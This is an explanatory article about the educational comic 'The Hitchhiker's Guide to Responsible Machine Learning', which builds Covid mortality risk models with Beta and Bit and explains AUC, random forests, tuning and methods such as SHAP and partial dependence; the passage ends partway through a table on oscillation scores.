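# The Hitchhiker's Guide to Responsible Machine Learning, the comic by Biecek, Kozak and Zawada

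## What is the book, and why was it made as a comic?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Responsible Machine Learning* (2022), by Przemysław Biecek, Anna Kozak and Aleksander Zawada, is a 52-page introduction to predictive modelling, part textbook and part comic. Its main characters, Beta and Bit, build a model of the risk of dying from Covid, examine how it behaves and turn it into an app. Machine learning means letting a computer fit such a model to data. In the book, "responsible" means that the analysts also understand the algorithm, the software and the whole process, and test the model before anyone relies on it.

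Biecek is a professor at the Warsaw University of Technology and the University of Warsaw and leads MI2.AI, a research group that works on explaining what machine learning models do. ELLIIT's short biography, *Przemyslaw Biecek*, lists his comics under "Trivia" as something he makes in his spare time. The 2022 edition credits Biecek, Kozak and Zawada as authors. Zawada drew the illustrations and the cover, and Biecek alone signed the preface. The publisher is SmarterPoland.pl, a Warsaw foundation that Biecek set up to spread data analysis skills.

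The book alternates comic spreads with text spreads. The left-hand page of a text spread gives the intuition behind a method, followed, mostly on the right, by code in R, a programming language for statistics. The margins contain formulas, small charts and references. The statistician Dianne Cook, whose comment appears in Beta and Bit's *About this book*, flipped from comic to comic first and treated the text as the filling of the sandwich. The plot makes sense without the code, so readers can follow it this way, but they can also finish the story without learning any of the methods.

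### Models, data and black boxes

A predictive model is a function that takes data about a case, such as a patient, and returns a prediction, such as a risk score. The first example in the 2022 edition is a few lines of R that use only a person's age. For Steve, who is 25, the function returns 0.00045, a risk of death of 45 in 100,000. Computers usually build such functions from data, but Biecek and colleagues stress that any function can serve as a model, no matter who wrote it or how.

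Beta and Bit need a score that ranks patients by their risk of dying, rather than a prediction of who will die. A health service can use the ranking to decide who first gets a vaccine or a pulse oximeter (a clip that measures oxygen in the blood).

Analysts fit a model to training data, which here means records of patients whose outcomes are already known. In the book, these are 10,000 records from spring 2020, including 513 deaths. A flexible model can fit the chance quirks of such records as well as their real patterns. This is called overfitting, and it makes a test on the same records nearly useless. Beta and Bit therefore judge their models on a separate set from summer 2020, the validation data. Analysts who have only one set of records often hold back part of it, perhaps a fifth, for testing. In their review of the book, *Ingredients for Responsible Machine Learning*, Marmolejo-Ramos,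 Ospina and colleagues (2022) reserve the phrase "true validation" for a test on new data. The summer set fits that description better than a held-back fifth would, because a later season can differ from an earlier one in ways that a random split of the same months would hide.

Anyone can check the age function line by line. The most elaborate model in the book, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data, and nobody can hold all those trees in mind at once. People usually call such a model a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but not why one leads to the other. Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues (2021), in *dalex*, observe that more data and computing power have made these models more complex. They call the accumulated burden "opaqueness debt" and say its symptoms include discrimination, results that others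 cannot reproduce, and performance that declines as the data drift away from what the model was fitted to.

Covid made the problem urgent. In *Responsible Prediction Making of COVID-19 Mortality (Student Abstract)*, Baniecki and Biecek (2021) reviewed the literature on Covid diagnosis and prognosis and found that most of the models fell short of the principles of responsible AI, which they say include fairness, explainability and accountability. So when Biecek wrote about this fault in the comic, he had already found it in his own field, in models meant for patients.

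### The story

Beta is a mathematician who wants every analysis to rest on solid foundations. Her brother, Bit, is a programmer who builds robots and, in the words of the Beta and Bit project page, "usually acts first then thinks". Most of the comic's action comes from Bit wanting a quick result while Beta wants another check or another model.

The two characters have to estimate the risk of death after infection and suggest the order, by age, in which people should get the vaccine. They aren't given any data. As Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues retell the plot, the pair therefore start by reading about the disease to learn its terms, then look for a data set that resembles the population they care about. They explore and clean the data before trying their first algorithm.

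The third character, DALEX, matters most at this point. It is a robot that the reviewers call "a friendly version of a Dalek", after the villains of the television series *Doctor Who*. At key steps of the work, it demands explanations of the models, and Beta and Bit provide them. It also represents Biecek's DALEX software package, which analysts use to examine models in R. With the robot, the pair move from a single decision tree to a random forest, tune the forest, and examine its predictions for the whole population and then for individual patients.

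The plot generally advances by having the characters try one approach after another, as in a picture caption from Biecek's own account of the comic: "Still have time? Let's try yet another approach!" In the last part, the three characters release an app in which anyone can enter their age, sex and illnesses to see their risk.

The comic shows two people disagreeing about whether to try a different model, explore the data another way or look for other data, and it shows how much time each choice takes them. An ordinary textbook, by contrast, tends to present the model that worked.

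### What the authors set out to do

Data scientists often ask Biecek how to build predictive models responsibly, and he opens the 2022 preface with that question. It is hard, he writes, because the people involved want different things:

- Developers care about automating the training of a model, monitoring its performance and finding its bugs.
- Users want explanations, transparency and security.
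- Society has an interest in fairness, bias and ethics.
- Regulators look at the consequences of putting a model to work, above all on a large scale.

Biecek then narrows this to algorithms, software and process. Analysts should not use a complex algorithm without understanding how it works. They need good tools because training an advanced model takes a lot of computation. Knowing the tools helps little without knowing when to use them, so the subject also includes planning, deadlines and communication. The text pages cover the algorithms and software, and the comic covers the process. Fairness, which the preface assigns to society at large, is not one of the three.

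The 2022 edition also has a more scholarly aim, which is to bridge the two cultures of modelling that the statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001. One tries to capture the laws of nature, and the other focuses on how well a model predicts. Analysts can study an effective model to learn something about the disease, then use that knowledge to build a better model. The book follows that order, covering how to build models in the first part and how to examine them in the second.

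*But what is it all about?* (Biecek, 2023), the preface to the online edition, drops both the list of interested parties and the three elements. Biecek's answer to the same question is now "test, test and test them all over again". He wants analysts to measure a model's accuracy, but also to check whether it is stable and whether its behaviour agrees with what experts in the field already know. The newer answer is easier to act on and describes the contents better, since about half of the book examines models that Beta and Bit have already built. It is also narrower, because a team could test a model thoroughly and still have no view on who should be allowed to use it.

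### Why a comic

The July 2021 post announcing *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Responsible Machine Learning* on the group's ResponsibleML blog opens with the novelist Olga Tokarczuk, who had just said in an interview that she no longer thinks about books when she thinks about literature. Her remark leads to the question of how to tell the story of responsible machine learning, and the group called its answer, the comic, an experiment.

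Biecek gave a fuller explanation a few months later in *Backstage*, a post on the making of the comic. He had been reading *The Experience Economy* by Joseph Pine and James Gilmore, about the growing importance of experience in what people choose to buy, and he connects this trend with "edutainment", the mixture of education and entertainment. He is wary of much of what is called edutainment and asks how much education it really contains. His model for doing it well is Hans Rosling, the Swedish physician who made global statistics gripping in his talks and in the book *Factfulness*.

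Biecek wanted the comic to offer more than a good story. People can read about Geralt, the hero of the *Witcher* books, or play him in a computer game, and Biecek sees textbook exercises as the old-fashioned equivalent of the game. So each stage of the comic comes with code and data. A reader who doubts one of Beta's decisions can change the depth of a tree, rerun the code and see the result.

He also criticizes what he calls the myth of automation, in which someone throws data into a tool, clicks a button, and gets a finished model. In the comic, Beta and Bit instead go through four rounds of model-building, each producing a more complex and more effective model than the last. They build the first model before they have any new data, because published medical knowledge is often enough to start from. Each round teaches them something about the disease that they can use in the next. This process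 would be hard to show in a chapter that presents one algorithm and its formula, which justifies the comic form more clearly than its entertainment value does.

The comic reflects Biecek's broader belief that the ability to analyse data is comparable to the ability to read. In the Warsaw University of Technology interview *Zbudować więź ze sztuczną inteligencją*, he makes this comparison and says it is why his foundation makes material for schoolchildren as well as adults. He argues from conviction and his experience as a teacher, and does not cite any trial in which readers learned more from a comic than from plain text.

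### The real Covid model

The story has a factual basis. In the first half of 2020, Biecek's group joined MOCOS (MOdelling COronavirus Spread), an international team that Tyll Krüger of the Wrocław University of Technology had founded. Its members, from Poland, Germany and the Philippines, projected the pandemic's course and advised national and regional authorities. According to Warsaw University of Technology's *Scientists analyze the development of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Biecek's group studied the risk factors for severe illness and death among people with a confirmed infection.

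The data came through the National Institute of Hygiene (PZH), Poland's public health institute, and covered every patient whom the sanitary inspectorate reached between March and August 2020. The modellers found some bias even in so complete a set. In April the virus was spreading faster among coal miners, who were more likely to be young men, and this may have shifted the death rates for that month.

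The group put its model online at crs19.pl, where visitors could enter their age, sex and existing illnesses and get an estimate of their risk. According to the site, the estimate is based on more than 50,000 people in Poland who tested positive for the virus in a PCR test, which is done in a laboratory. Biecek had expected epidemiologists to be interested, but many people outside the field were also curious or worried, and major media in Poland and Germany reported on the calculator.

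It is harder to say how much good the model did. In the university interview, Biecek says that if an official has 100,000 pulse oximeters to hand out, for example, the model can suggest who would benefit most. His group met every week with the health ministry, PZH and other modellers, and he says the results were used, though no final decision rested on a single model. He says estimating a risk is much easier than predicting what will happen once a tool is in use. He cannot say that he saved a life, as a doctor can, but he believes the overall effect was positive.

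Readers of the book work with artificial data, which the authors generated to preserve the relations in those patients' records. The authors disclose this in both the text and the online materials. Using artificial data protects the patients' privacy and lets anyone repeat every calculation. However, readers can check only the calculations, not the medical conclusions, because repeating the calculations would not reveal a mistake in how the authors imitated the real data.

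### Biecek's other books, and the editions

Beta and Bit predate the pandemic. *Wykaz opublikowanych prac naukowych, osiągnięć dydaktycznych* (Biecek, 2022) lists a 2015–2016 grant from the Foundation for Polish Science for their adventures and four popular books about them, all in Polish. These are *Pieczara Pietraszki* (2015), *Jak długo żyją Muffinki?* (2016), *Wykresy unplugged* (2018), on charts, and *W pogoni za nieskończonością* (2018), a comic that other people wrote and drew. The series also includes, in English, *Chart Runners*, short essays on how to draw a good chart, and *Chaos Game*, on fractals. Biecek also writes for the Polish science monthly *Delta*. In a July 2023 article, *Skoro wszystkie modele są błędne, to które są użyteczne?*, Biecek (2023) starts from the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful, and asks which ones are useful.

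Biecek based the comic on *Explanatory Model Analysis*, a 320-page textbook he published with Tomasz Burzykowski in 2021, and he sends readers there for the mathematics. The textbook won a Polish prize for an outstanding monograph in computer science. Its title is Biecek's preferred name for methods that examine how a trained model behaves, a field most people call explainable AI. DALEX, the software used in the comic, is also his. He described the R version in 2018, and a Python version followed. DALEX has been downloaded more than 200,000 times, according to Land of Masters' *Virus Infection Risk Calculator from Poland*, an article on a Polish technology site. The comic therefore introduces newcomers to one group's tools as well as to the field. Its first model, the little age function, is inside a DALEX wrapper by the end of page 11.

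The July 2021 announcement promised the book for that autumn. Its public code repository opened on 21 August, according to Ecosyste.ms' *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Responsible Machine Learning*. The free online version came out in the last months of 2021, since Biecek writes in *Backstage* that it appeared "a month ago" and refers to January 2022 as still to come. The print version followed on 13 February 2022, according to the listing from the bookseller Abbey's, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Responsible Machine Learning*. These versions have code only in R. The 2023 edition, free online and sold as a paperback, adds Python and divides the material into ten parts.

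This edition is still the latest in English on the project's own pages. Several models from the real study did not fit into its 52 pages, including a logistic regression with curved effects that had given very promising results. Biecek wrote in 2021 that there might one day be a Part II, but the series page lists three stories, none of them a Part II.

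## How do Beta and Bit build their models?

Biecek and colleagues tell readers to judge models by a measure that fits the problem. Beta and Bit want to rank patients by risk, so they use the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

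The pair then build four models: a table of US death rates turned into a function, a decision tree, a random forest, and a random forest with tuned settings. The 2022 edition compares this process to agile software development, in which a team makes a rough version early and improves it in rounds. They run the same test on every model, using the summer 2020 data.

### A model made by hand

During the pandemic the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published a table comparing the death rate in each age group with the rate among children aged 5 to 17. The book uses the version that was online in May 2021. The table gives only ratios, so the book takes the risk for children aged 5 to 17, 0.003%, from Polish data. The model looks up the ratio for a patient's age and multiplies it by 0.00003.

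| Age | Ratio | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 2 | 0.00006 |
| 5–17 | 1 | 0.00003 |
| 18–29 | 15 | 0.00045 |
| 30–39 | 45 | 0.00135 |
| 40–49 | 130 | 0.0039 |
| 50–64 | 400 | 0.012 |
| 65–74 | 1,100 | 0.033 |
| 75–84 | 2,800 | 0.084 |
| 85 and over | 7,900 | 0.237 |

For Steve, who is 25, the calculation is 15 × 0.00003 = 0.00045, or 0.045%. For a 76-year-old, it is 2,800 × 0.00003 = 0.084, or 8.4%. The code lists Steve as diabetic, but this doesn't affect his result because the function uses only his age.

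This model has an AUC of 0.907 on the summer data, although nobody trained it on any patient records. The Polish starting risk doesn't affect the AUC, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the order of the patients. The exact ratios hardly matter either. The 30 March version of CDC's *Risk for COVID-19 Infection, Hospitalization, and Death By Age Group* (2021) has 3,200 and 8,700 where the book has 2,800 and 7,900, but it puts the age groups in the same order, so it would give the same AUC.

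The scores are less reliable as probabilities. They are meant to give the risk of death after a diagnosis, but according to the CDC notes of July 2021, the agency divided deaths by the whole population of each age group, infected or not. The resulting error is probably modest, because in the March table adults had at most about twice the children's rate of known infection, while the death ratios run into the thousands. MI2's *Step 0. Hello model!*, the opening chapter of the 2023 online edition, also adds a warning that the starting risk of 0.003% dates from the beginning of the pandemic and that the risk is now far smaller, since much of the population has immunity.

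The same model shows how to draw an ROC curve. A cutoff of 0.1, for example, flags every patient who scores above it. These are the patients aged 85 or over, 196 of the 10,000 summer patients. Of these, 51 died, which is 21.9% of all deaths (the recall, or sensitivity), and 145 survived, which is 1.5% of all survivors. These two percentages give one point on the curve. A lower cutoff would also flag the 75-to-84 group and give a point further up and to the right. Nine possible scores allow ten cutoffs, and the curve joins the ten points.

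### What the data contain

Beta and Bit train the other three models on the 10,000 patient records from the spring. They first compare the 513 patients who died with the 9,487 who survived. Medical papers usually open with this kind of summary, which is why analysts call it "Table 1".

| | Survived | Died | Known before infection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 44.2 | 74.4 | Yes |
| Male | 48.0% | 52.8% | Yes |
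| Cardiovascular disease | 8.8% | 53.2% | Yes |
| Diabetes | 2.7% | 15.2% | Yes |
| Neurological disease | 1.3% | 11.1% | Yes |
| Kidney disease | 1.2% | 12.1% | Yes |
| Cancer | 1.7% | 13.3% | Yes |
| Hospitalisation | 24.7% | 93.8% | No |
| Fever | 34.9% | 65.3% | No |
| Cough | 32.3% | 49.3% | No |

Beta and Bit delete hospitalisation, fever and cough from both datasets, which leaves age, sex and five groups of illness. By the table's counts, 17% of the patients who went to hospital died, against 0.4% of those who did not. A model that used hospitalisation would therefore do well on the summer data, but it would not help order a vaccine queue, because the people in the queue have not caught the virus yet. Analysts call this fault leakage, and the book's rule against it is "Do not condition on future!"

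Whether a variable is known in time depends on when someone will use the score. MI2's *Step 1. Data Exploration (EDA)* excludes fever and cough because nobody knows about them before infection, which is right for vaccination. The book's other example is handing out pulse oximeters. A clinic that gives them to people who have just tested positive would already know who has a fever, and could reasonably use that in its own model.

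The book also warns that the way records are collected can bias them. One of its examples is the outbreak among coal miners, which other sources confirm. *Coal mine workers make up a tenth of Poland's COVID-19 cases* (Tidey, 2020) reports that one company, JSW, had found 2,771 infections at its mines by 8 June. The book dates the faster spread to April, which may be too early. *Data-driven case fatality rate estimation for the primary lineage of SARS-CoV-2* (Gogolewski, Miasojedow et al., 2022) uses 28,769 cases from Poland's national surveillance system and places the surge among miners in weeks 19 to 22, in May. Of the 2,101 miners in that data, one died. Including many such patients lowers the overall death rate, but the virus remains just as dangerous to a 76-year-old.

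*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Responsible Machine Learning* also says that the data cover only people with symptoms who tested positive, and that people without symptoms are more likely to be young adults. This is hard to reconcile with the outbreak among miners. According to Notes from Poland's *Poland's infection rate would be falling if not for outbreak in mines* (2020), the health minister said in May that 97% of miners showed no signs of infection, while a state mining company was testing its workers in large numbers. If the data had left out everyone without symptoms, few of those miners could have distorted them. Gogolewski and colleagues found a larger share of asymptomatic cases in the same weeks, so the national records did include such people, and the book's description of its sample is probably too simple.

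The records were also less complete than the 2023 edition suggests when it calls them all the identified cases in Poland at the time. The extract that Gogolewski and colleagues took on 3 September 2020 contained 47% of the official count, partly because local offices were slow to register cases. Biecek's group may have had a fuller set, since its public calculator uses data from more than 50,000 people.

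### What readers can reproduce

The artificial data are in two public files of 10,000 simulated patients each, which the DALEX documentation page *Data for early COVID mortality* describes as "sufficient for the purposes of our exercise". When MI2 ran a workshop based on the comic in 2022, its code produced the same counts from these files as the book prints, including 513 deaths, 481 of them among hospitalised patients. Anyone can therefore reproduce the book's summary table exactly and its model results closely, though the printed AUCs only describe performance on simulated patients.

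The imitation data seem realistic on at least one point. In the real cases that Gogolewski and colleagues studied, 91.8% of those who died had been in hospital, close to the 93.8% in the book. But single columns are easier to match than combinations, such as how often an 80-year-old with kidney disease also has cancer, and a flexible model can exploit those combinations.

### The decision tree

A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions. As MI2's *Step 3. Grow a tree* explains, the algorithm starts with all patients in one group. It tries every variable and every cutoff, keeps the split that best separates patients who died from those who survived, and repeats the search inside each new group until it meets a stopping rule.

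The chapter compares splits using Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each outcome. It is 0 when everyone in a group has the same outcome. For all the spring data, it is 1 − (0.0513² + 0.9487²) = 0.0973. The algorithm calculates the impurity of the two groups that a split would create and averages them, weighting each by its size.

The chapter compares splitting the patients at ages 30, 50 and 70. A cut at 30 gives a very pure young group but leaves almost all the deaths spread through a large older group. The cut at 70 works best, even though each of its groups is less pure than the matching group at 30 or 50, because most patients are in its younger group, which is still fairly pure. When every age is considered, the finished tree splits first at 67. It ends in seven groups, or leaves, and a patient's score is the share of spring patients in the same leaf who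 died.

A deeper tree would have purer leaves but could overfit the spring data. The Python code limits the depth to three questions to reduce this risk. The R code uses a statistical test instead of Gini and splits a group only if the p-value is below 0.0001.

In R, the tree has an AUC of 0.914, slightly above the CDC table's 0.907. In Python, the chapter reports that the tree does worse than the table. MI2's *Step 2. Model Performance* warns that the two languages calculate the AUC differently by default, so readers should compare models only within one language. Even so, a hand-copied table of age ratios does about as well as a trained tree that also uses five kinds of illness. The tree is limited because it has so few leaves. In the workshop's output, at least 70% of the summer patients have the same score, 0.78%, so the tree can't rank them against each other.

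### The random forest

A shallow tree misses real patterns, while a deep one changes a lot when the data change a little. Random forests, which Breiman introduced in 2001, keep the deep trees and average away their instability. MI2's *Step 4. Plant a forest* describes the procedure:

1. Draw a new dataset from the training data by picking rows at random, with replacement, so that some patients appear several times and others not at all. Statisticians call this a bootstrap sample.
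2. Grow a deep tree on it. At each split, let the algorithm consider only a random handful of the variables.
3. Repeat many times, and average the trees' predictions for each new patient.

Averaging helps most when the trees make different mistakes, and both kinds of randomness are meant to make the trees differ. If age were available at every split, nearly all the trees would start with almost the same split. The workshop's forest has 500 trees, with two of the seven variables available at each split. Each tree's sample also leaves out some patients, so analysts can test the tree on them without using the summer data.

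The book's random forest reaches an AUC of 0.943, which is the largest improvement in the story. Averaging hundreds of trees produces many more distinct scores than a single tree with seven leaves, and therefore far fewer patients have the same score.

### Tuning

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the number of trees and their maximum depth. Tuning is the search for good values. In MI2's *Step 5. Hyperparameter Optimisation*, the R code tries ten random combinations of four hyperparameters: the number of trees (50 to 500), their maximum depth (1 to 10), the rule for choosing splits (one of two), and a limit on how lopsided a split can be.

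The code scores each combination with five-fold cross-validation. It divides the spring data into five parts of 2,000 patients each, trains a forest on four parts, measures its AUC on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Ten combinations therefore take 50 forests, and the code then trains a last one on all the spring data with the best settings. According to the chapter, the summer data must play no part in this. Otherwise, the settings would suit those particular patients, and the final test would overstate the model's performance.

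The winning model has 264 trees with a maximum depth of 9. Its AUC is 0.927 in cross-validation and 0.945 on the summer data. Models don't usually do better on data from a new season than on held-out data from the old one. The most likely explanation is that the summer patients were easier to rank. A logistic regression in the workshop also does better on the summer data, with an AUC of 0.941 compared with 0.925 on the spring data it was fitted to.

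Tuning raised the AUC by only 0.002. The workshop's forest gets nearly all of that gain with default settings, scoring 0.944. MI2 concedes that random forests are "not very tunable" and adds, "Still, we had to try!" In the plot, each model is more complex and more effective than the last. The logistic regression is a bigger challenge to that progression, because it has only eight coefficients and an intercept, which fit on a few lines, yet comes within 0.004 of the tuned forest. An analyst who valued being able to read the model could choose it and lose very little. The book gives no margins of error to show whether differences this small are meaningful.

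### Why accuracy misleads

The book introduces accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, using morning sickness as a test for pregnancy. Among 100 pregnant women, 39 have morning sickness; among 1,000 women who are not pregnant, 150 have it. The test is right for 889 of the 1,100, or 81%. Answering "not pregnant" every time would be right for 91% but would never detect a pregnancy.

The same problem is more severe for the Covid models, though readers have to work this out from the book's output. The printed recall, precision and accuracy are consistent only if 233 of the 10,000 summer patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would be 97.67% accurate. The counts in this table were calculated the same way from the outputs of the book and the workshop.

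| Model (R) | AUC | Cutoff | Patients flagged | Deaths among them, of 233 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival for everyone | 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 | 97.67% |
| CDC table | 0.907 | 0.1 | 196 | 51 | 96.73% |
| Decision tree | 0.914 | 0.1 | 1,347 | 201 | 88.22% |
| Random forest | 0.943 | 0.5 | 23 | 10 | 97.64% |
| Tuned forest | 0.945 | 0.5 | 15 | 6 | 97.64% |
| Workshop forest | 0.944 | 0.1 | 1,367 | 210 | 88.20% |
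| Workshop logistic regression | 0.941 | 0.1 | 1,065 | 197 | 90.96% |

A baseline that uses no information about the patients has the highest accuracy. The tuned random forest is a close second, and six of the 15 people it flagged died.

The recall figures in the book's R outputs can also mislead readers about the forests, because the models use different cutoffs. The R code sets the cutoff to 0.1 for the CDC table and the tree but leaves it at the software's default of 0.5 for both forests. Very few patients have a predicted risk of death above 0.5, so the tuned forest's recall is under 3%, compared with 86% for the tree. With the cutoff at 0.1, the workshop's untuned forest identifies 210 of the 233 deaths. The Python code avoids the problem by using 0.1 throughout.

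The table also gives the models' performance in terms a health service could use. With about 1,350 pulse oximeters, the tree's ranking would reach 201 of the people who died and the forest's would reach 210, compared with about 31 if the devices were handed out at random. The forest's extra 0.03 of AUC corresponds here to reaching nine more people out of 10,000 patients. The gap could be larger or smaller with a different number of devices, because the AUC sums up the whole ranking and a health service cares mainly about the top of it.

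### A good ranking with the wrong probabilities

The death rate fell from 5.1% in the spring dataset to 2.3% in the summer dataset. It also fell in the real records. Based on the counts that Gogolewski and colleagues give, 6.2% of patients infected in March and April died, compared with 3.9% in May and June and 1.2% in July and August. The last figure is probably too low, since many of the cases had no recorded outcome yet.

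The AUC cannot detect a change like this. If everyone's risk halved, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same, but every predicted probability would be twice what it should be. If the rate fell only because younger people were catching the virus, the predictions for each age could still be right.

The workshop's output suggests that the spring-trained scores were too high, at least for the patients with the highest scores. Of the 1,347 summer patients whom the tree flagged, at least 1,000 had a predicted risk of 19.9% or more, so the group's average predicted risk was at least 17%, but 14.9% of the group died. This does no harm when the scores are used to decide who gets an oximeter first. It matters more in a public calculator, where people read the number as their own chance of dying. *Explanation is a process* (Biecek, 2023), a tutorial based on the same material, makes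 monitoring the last step of responsible modelling because the future usually differs from the training data.

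## How does the book teach readers to question a model?

Beta and Bit have scored four models, but the scores don't show how each model arrives at its predictions. They can learn a lot about the CDC table and the decision tree by reading them, but they need dedicated tools for the random forests. The 2022 edition takes its reason for comparing the models from Breiman's paper on the two cultures of modelling, which points out that several models can predict equally well yet describe the same data differently. Breiman named this effect after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. When two models have the same AUC, an analyst can't use it to choose between their descriptions and has to examine the descriptions themselves.

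Biecek and colleagues compare all four models at most steps, instead of explaining only the best one. The models differ in performance, but the two forests are nearly tied, and so are the CDC table and the decision tree.

The models come from different software and return their predictions in different forms, so the DALEX package wraps each one in an object called an explainer before they are compared. The explainer holds the model, a function that gets its predictions, the validation data with the true outcomes, and a label for the charts. The same command then works whether the model is a nine-row table or a forest of hundreds of trees. The methods only feed in data and record the predictions, so they work on any black-box model.

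The book arranges the explanation methods in a pyramid, where each lower level gives a more detailed view of the model. Some methods are global and describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, while others are local and explain a single prediction.

### Which variables matter

The first global method is permutation importance. The analyst takes one column of the summer data, such as age, and shuffles it, so that each patient gets somebody else's age. If the model relies on age, its ranking of the patients gets worse. *Step 6. Variable-importance*, a chapter of the 2023 edition, defines the importance of variable i as

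VI(i) = L(f, X^perm(i), y) − L(f, X, y)

Here f is the model, X the data, y the true outcomes, and X^perm(i) the data with column i shuffled. L measures how badly the model performs, in this case as 1 − AUC. This calculation doesn't require retraining the model.

In the chapter's R output, shuffling age lowers the random forest's AUC by 0.158, from 0.943 to about 0.785. Shuffling cardiovascular disease lowers it by 0.021, and no other variable lowers it by more than 0.008. Shuffling everything leaves an AUC of about 0.52, close to that of a random ranking, as expected.

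Age is the most important variable in all four models. It is the only variable in the CDC table. The tree also relies on cancer and cardiovascular disease, and the two forests use more of the variables.

A variable with a low score can still have a large effect on a few people. Cancer scores 0.006, yet 68 of the 226 spring patients with cancer died. Few patients have cancer, so shuffling that column changes few records. The score measures how much a variable helps to rank the whole population. An analyst who dropped cancer because of its low score would be wrong about the patients who have it.

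Diabetes illustrates Breiman's point. It is the third most important variable in the random forest. In the workshop's logistic regression, which ranks patients almost as well, its coefficient is 0.13 with a standard error of 0.17, so it could easily be zero. The forest uses diabetes as a warning sign, but in the regression it adds little once age and the other illnesses are known. Readers can't tell from the AUC which description is better.

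The chapter warns that shuffling a variable can make it look less important than it is when it is correlated with others. Older people have more heart disease, for example, so a forest can recover some of the lost information from age after the heart disease column is shuffled. The chapter suggests shuffling related variables together, such as all the illnesses, and recommends a triplot, a chart that shows which variables are correlated and how important each group is.

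The word "importance" is ambiguous. *One Permutation Is All You Need* (2025) distinguishes between a variable's importance in the true model of the population, its importance or replaceability in a class of similar models, and its importance in one particular model. The comic measures the last, so its scores show how much this forest relies on age. A different forest could rely on age less.

### How the prediction changes with age

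Knowing that age matters doesn't tell an analyst where the risk starts to climb. For this the book uses partial dependence, which *Step 7. Partial Dependence and Accumulated Local Effects* defines as

PD(i, t) = E[f(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, t, xᵢ₊₁, …, xₚ)]

E stands for the average over the data. To find the value at age 40, the software sets every patient's age to 40, leaves their sex and illnesses unchanged, and averages the 10,000 predictions. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve.

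The four curves have roughly the same shape, but Biecek notes in his 2023 tutorial that the steep rise tends to come at around 65 in the models fitted to the spring data and comes later in the CDC model. The tree is too shallow to show that risk keeps rising among the oldest patients.

Setting everyone's age to the same value also creates some unrealistic patients. When that age is 5, the average includes predictions for thousands of records that belonged to adults, some of them with heart disease and diabetes. The chapter calls such cases "off-manifold", meaning that they lie outside the range of real data. The model was trained on few or no such patients, so its predictions for them are mostly guesswork.

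The book addresses this problem with accumulated local effects (ALE), though it leaves the details to Biecek's textbook. To estimate the effect of going from age 70 to 71, the software takes only patients of about that age, compares the model's predictions for each patient at both ages, and averages the differences. Every record stays close to its true age, so a child's record is never given an age of 85. Adding up the averages gives a curve across all ages.

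A single average curve can also hide differences between patients. The chapter therefore shows how to draw separate curves for people with and without diabetes, or have the software group the patients' individual curves by shape. The individual curves are parallel if a model simply adds up the effects of its variables, so curves that aren't parallel show an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on another.

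### What drove one prediction

The local methods start with a patient called Steve. He was 25 and diabetic in the opening example, but here he is 76, with cardiovascular disease and no diabetes. The Python version of the tuned forest gives him a risk of 0.344.

A break-down plot shows how a prediction like this differs from the average. It starts from the average prediction for all patients. The software then sets every patient's age to Steve's and averages the predictions again. Next it also sets their heart disease status to his, and so on until every record matches his. Each change in the average is the contribution of the variable just set.

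However, the contributions can depend on the order in which the variables are fixed. In this invented example, the average risk is 0.02 and the patient's risk is 0.16. Fixing age first raises the average to 0.10, while fixing heart disease first raises it to 0.05.

| Invented example | Credit to age | Credit to heart disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age first (0.02 → 0.10 → 0.16) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
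| Heart disease first (0.02 → 0.05 → 0.16) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| SHAP (average of both orders) | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.14 |

Break-down uses a single order of variables, normally starting with those that contribute most. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) explains that these should come first because people usually associate a prediction with only a few variables. Here the method would start with age and attribute 0.06 to heart disease.

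SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, averages over all possible orders instead. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley looked for a fair way to divide a reward among players. The credit for variable j is

φⱼ = (1/p!) Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all p! orders of the p variables. S is the set of variables fixed before j, and v(S) is the average prediction with those variables fixed. Seven variables have 5,040 possible orders, so software often uses a random sample of those orders.

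Biecek's tutorial introduces Shapley's rule with an election. Parties A and B each hold 49% of the seats, and party C holds 2%. Any two can form a government, so C is as useful to a coalition as A or B, and the rule gives each party a third of the reward. The rule also gives nothing to a player who never contributes, and the shares always add up to the whole reward.

SHAP removes the arbitrary choice of order but loses some information. In the invented example, heart disease adds 0.03 before the patient's age is fixed and 0.06 afterwards. This difference is the interaction, and a doctor might want to know about it. The SHAP figure of 0.045 matches neither value. The software can add boxplots that show how much each contribution varies between orders. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a chapter of Biecek's textbook, mentions another remedy, finding the interactions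 and listing them as separate contributions.

Both methods share a weakness with partial dependence. Most implementations treat the variables as independent, so giving everyone Steve's age also produces unlikely patients.

### What if one value changed

Ceteris paribus, Latin for "other things being equal", is the last of the explanation methods. *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus* defines the profile of a patient x∗ as

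CP(t, i, x∗) = f(x∗₁, …, x∗ᵢ₋₁, t, x∗ᵢ₊₁, …, x∗ₚ)

The software changes one variable for Steve, holds the others fixed, and records the prediction for each value that variable could take. These predictions form Steve's profile, and averaging such profiles over all patients gives the partial dependence curve.

The chapter also turns each profile into a score called an oscillation. By default, this is the area between the profile and a flat line at the model's prediction for Steve. The more the prediction moves as the variable changes, the higher the score. The table compares these scores with the global importance of the same variables in the same random forest.

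| Variable | Global importance (loss of AUC) | Oscillation for Steve |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.158 | 0.229 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| Diabetes | 0.008 | 0.051 |
| Cancer | 0.006 | 0.096 |
| Kidney disease | 0.005 | 0.164 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.033 |
| Neurological disease | 0.001 | 0.032 |

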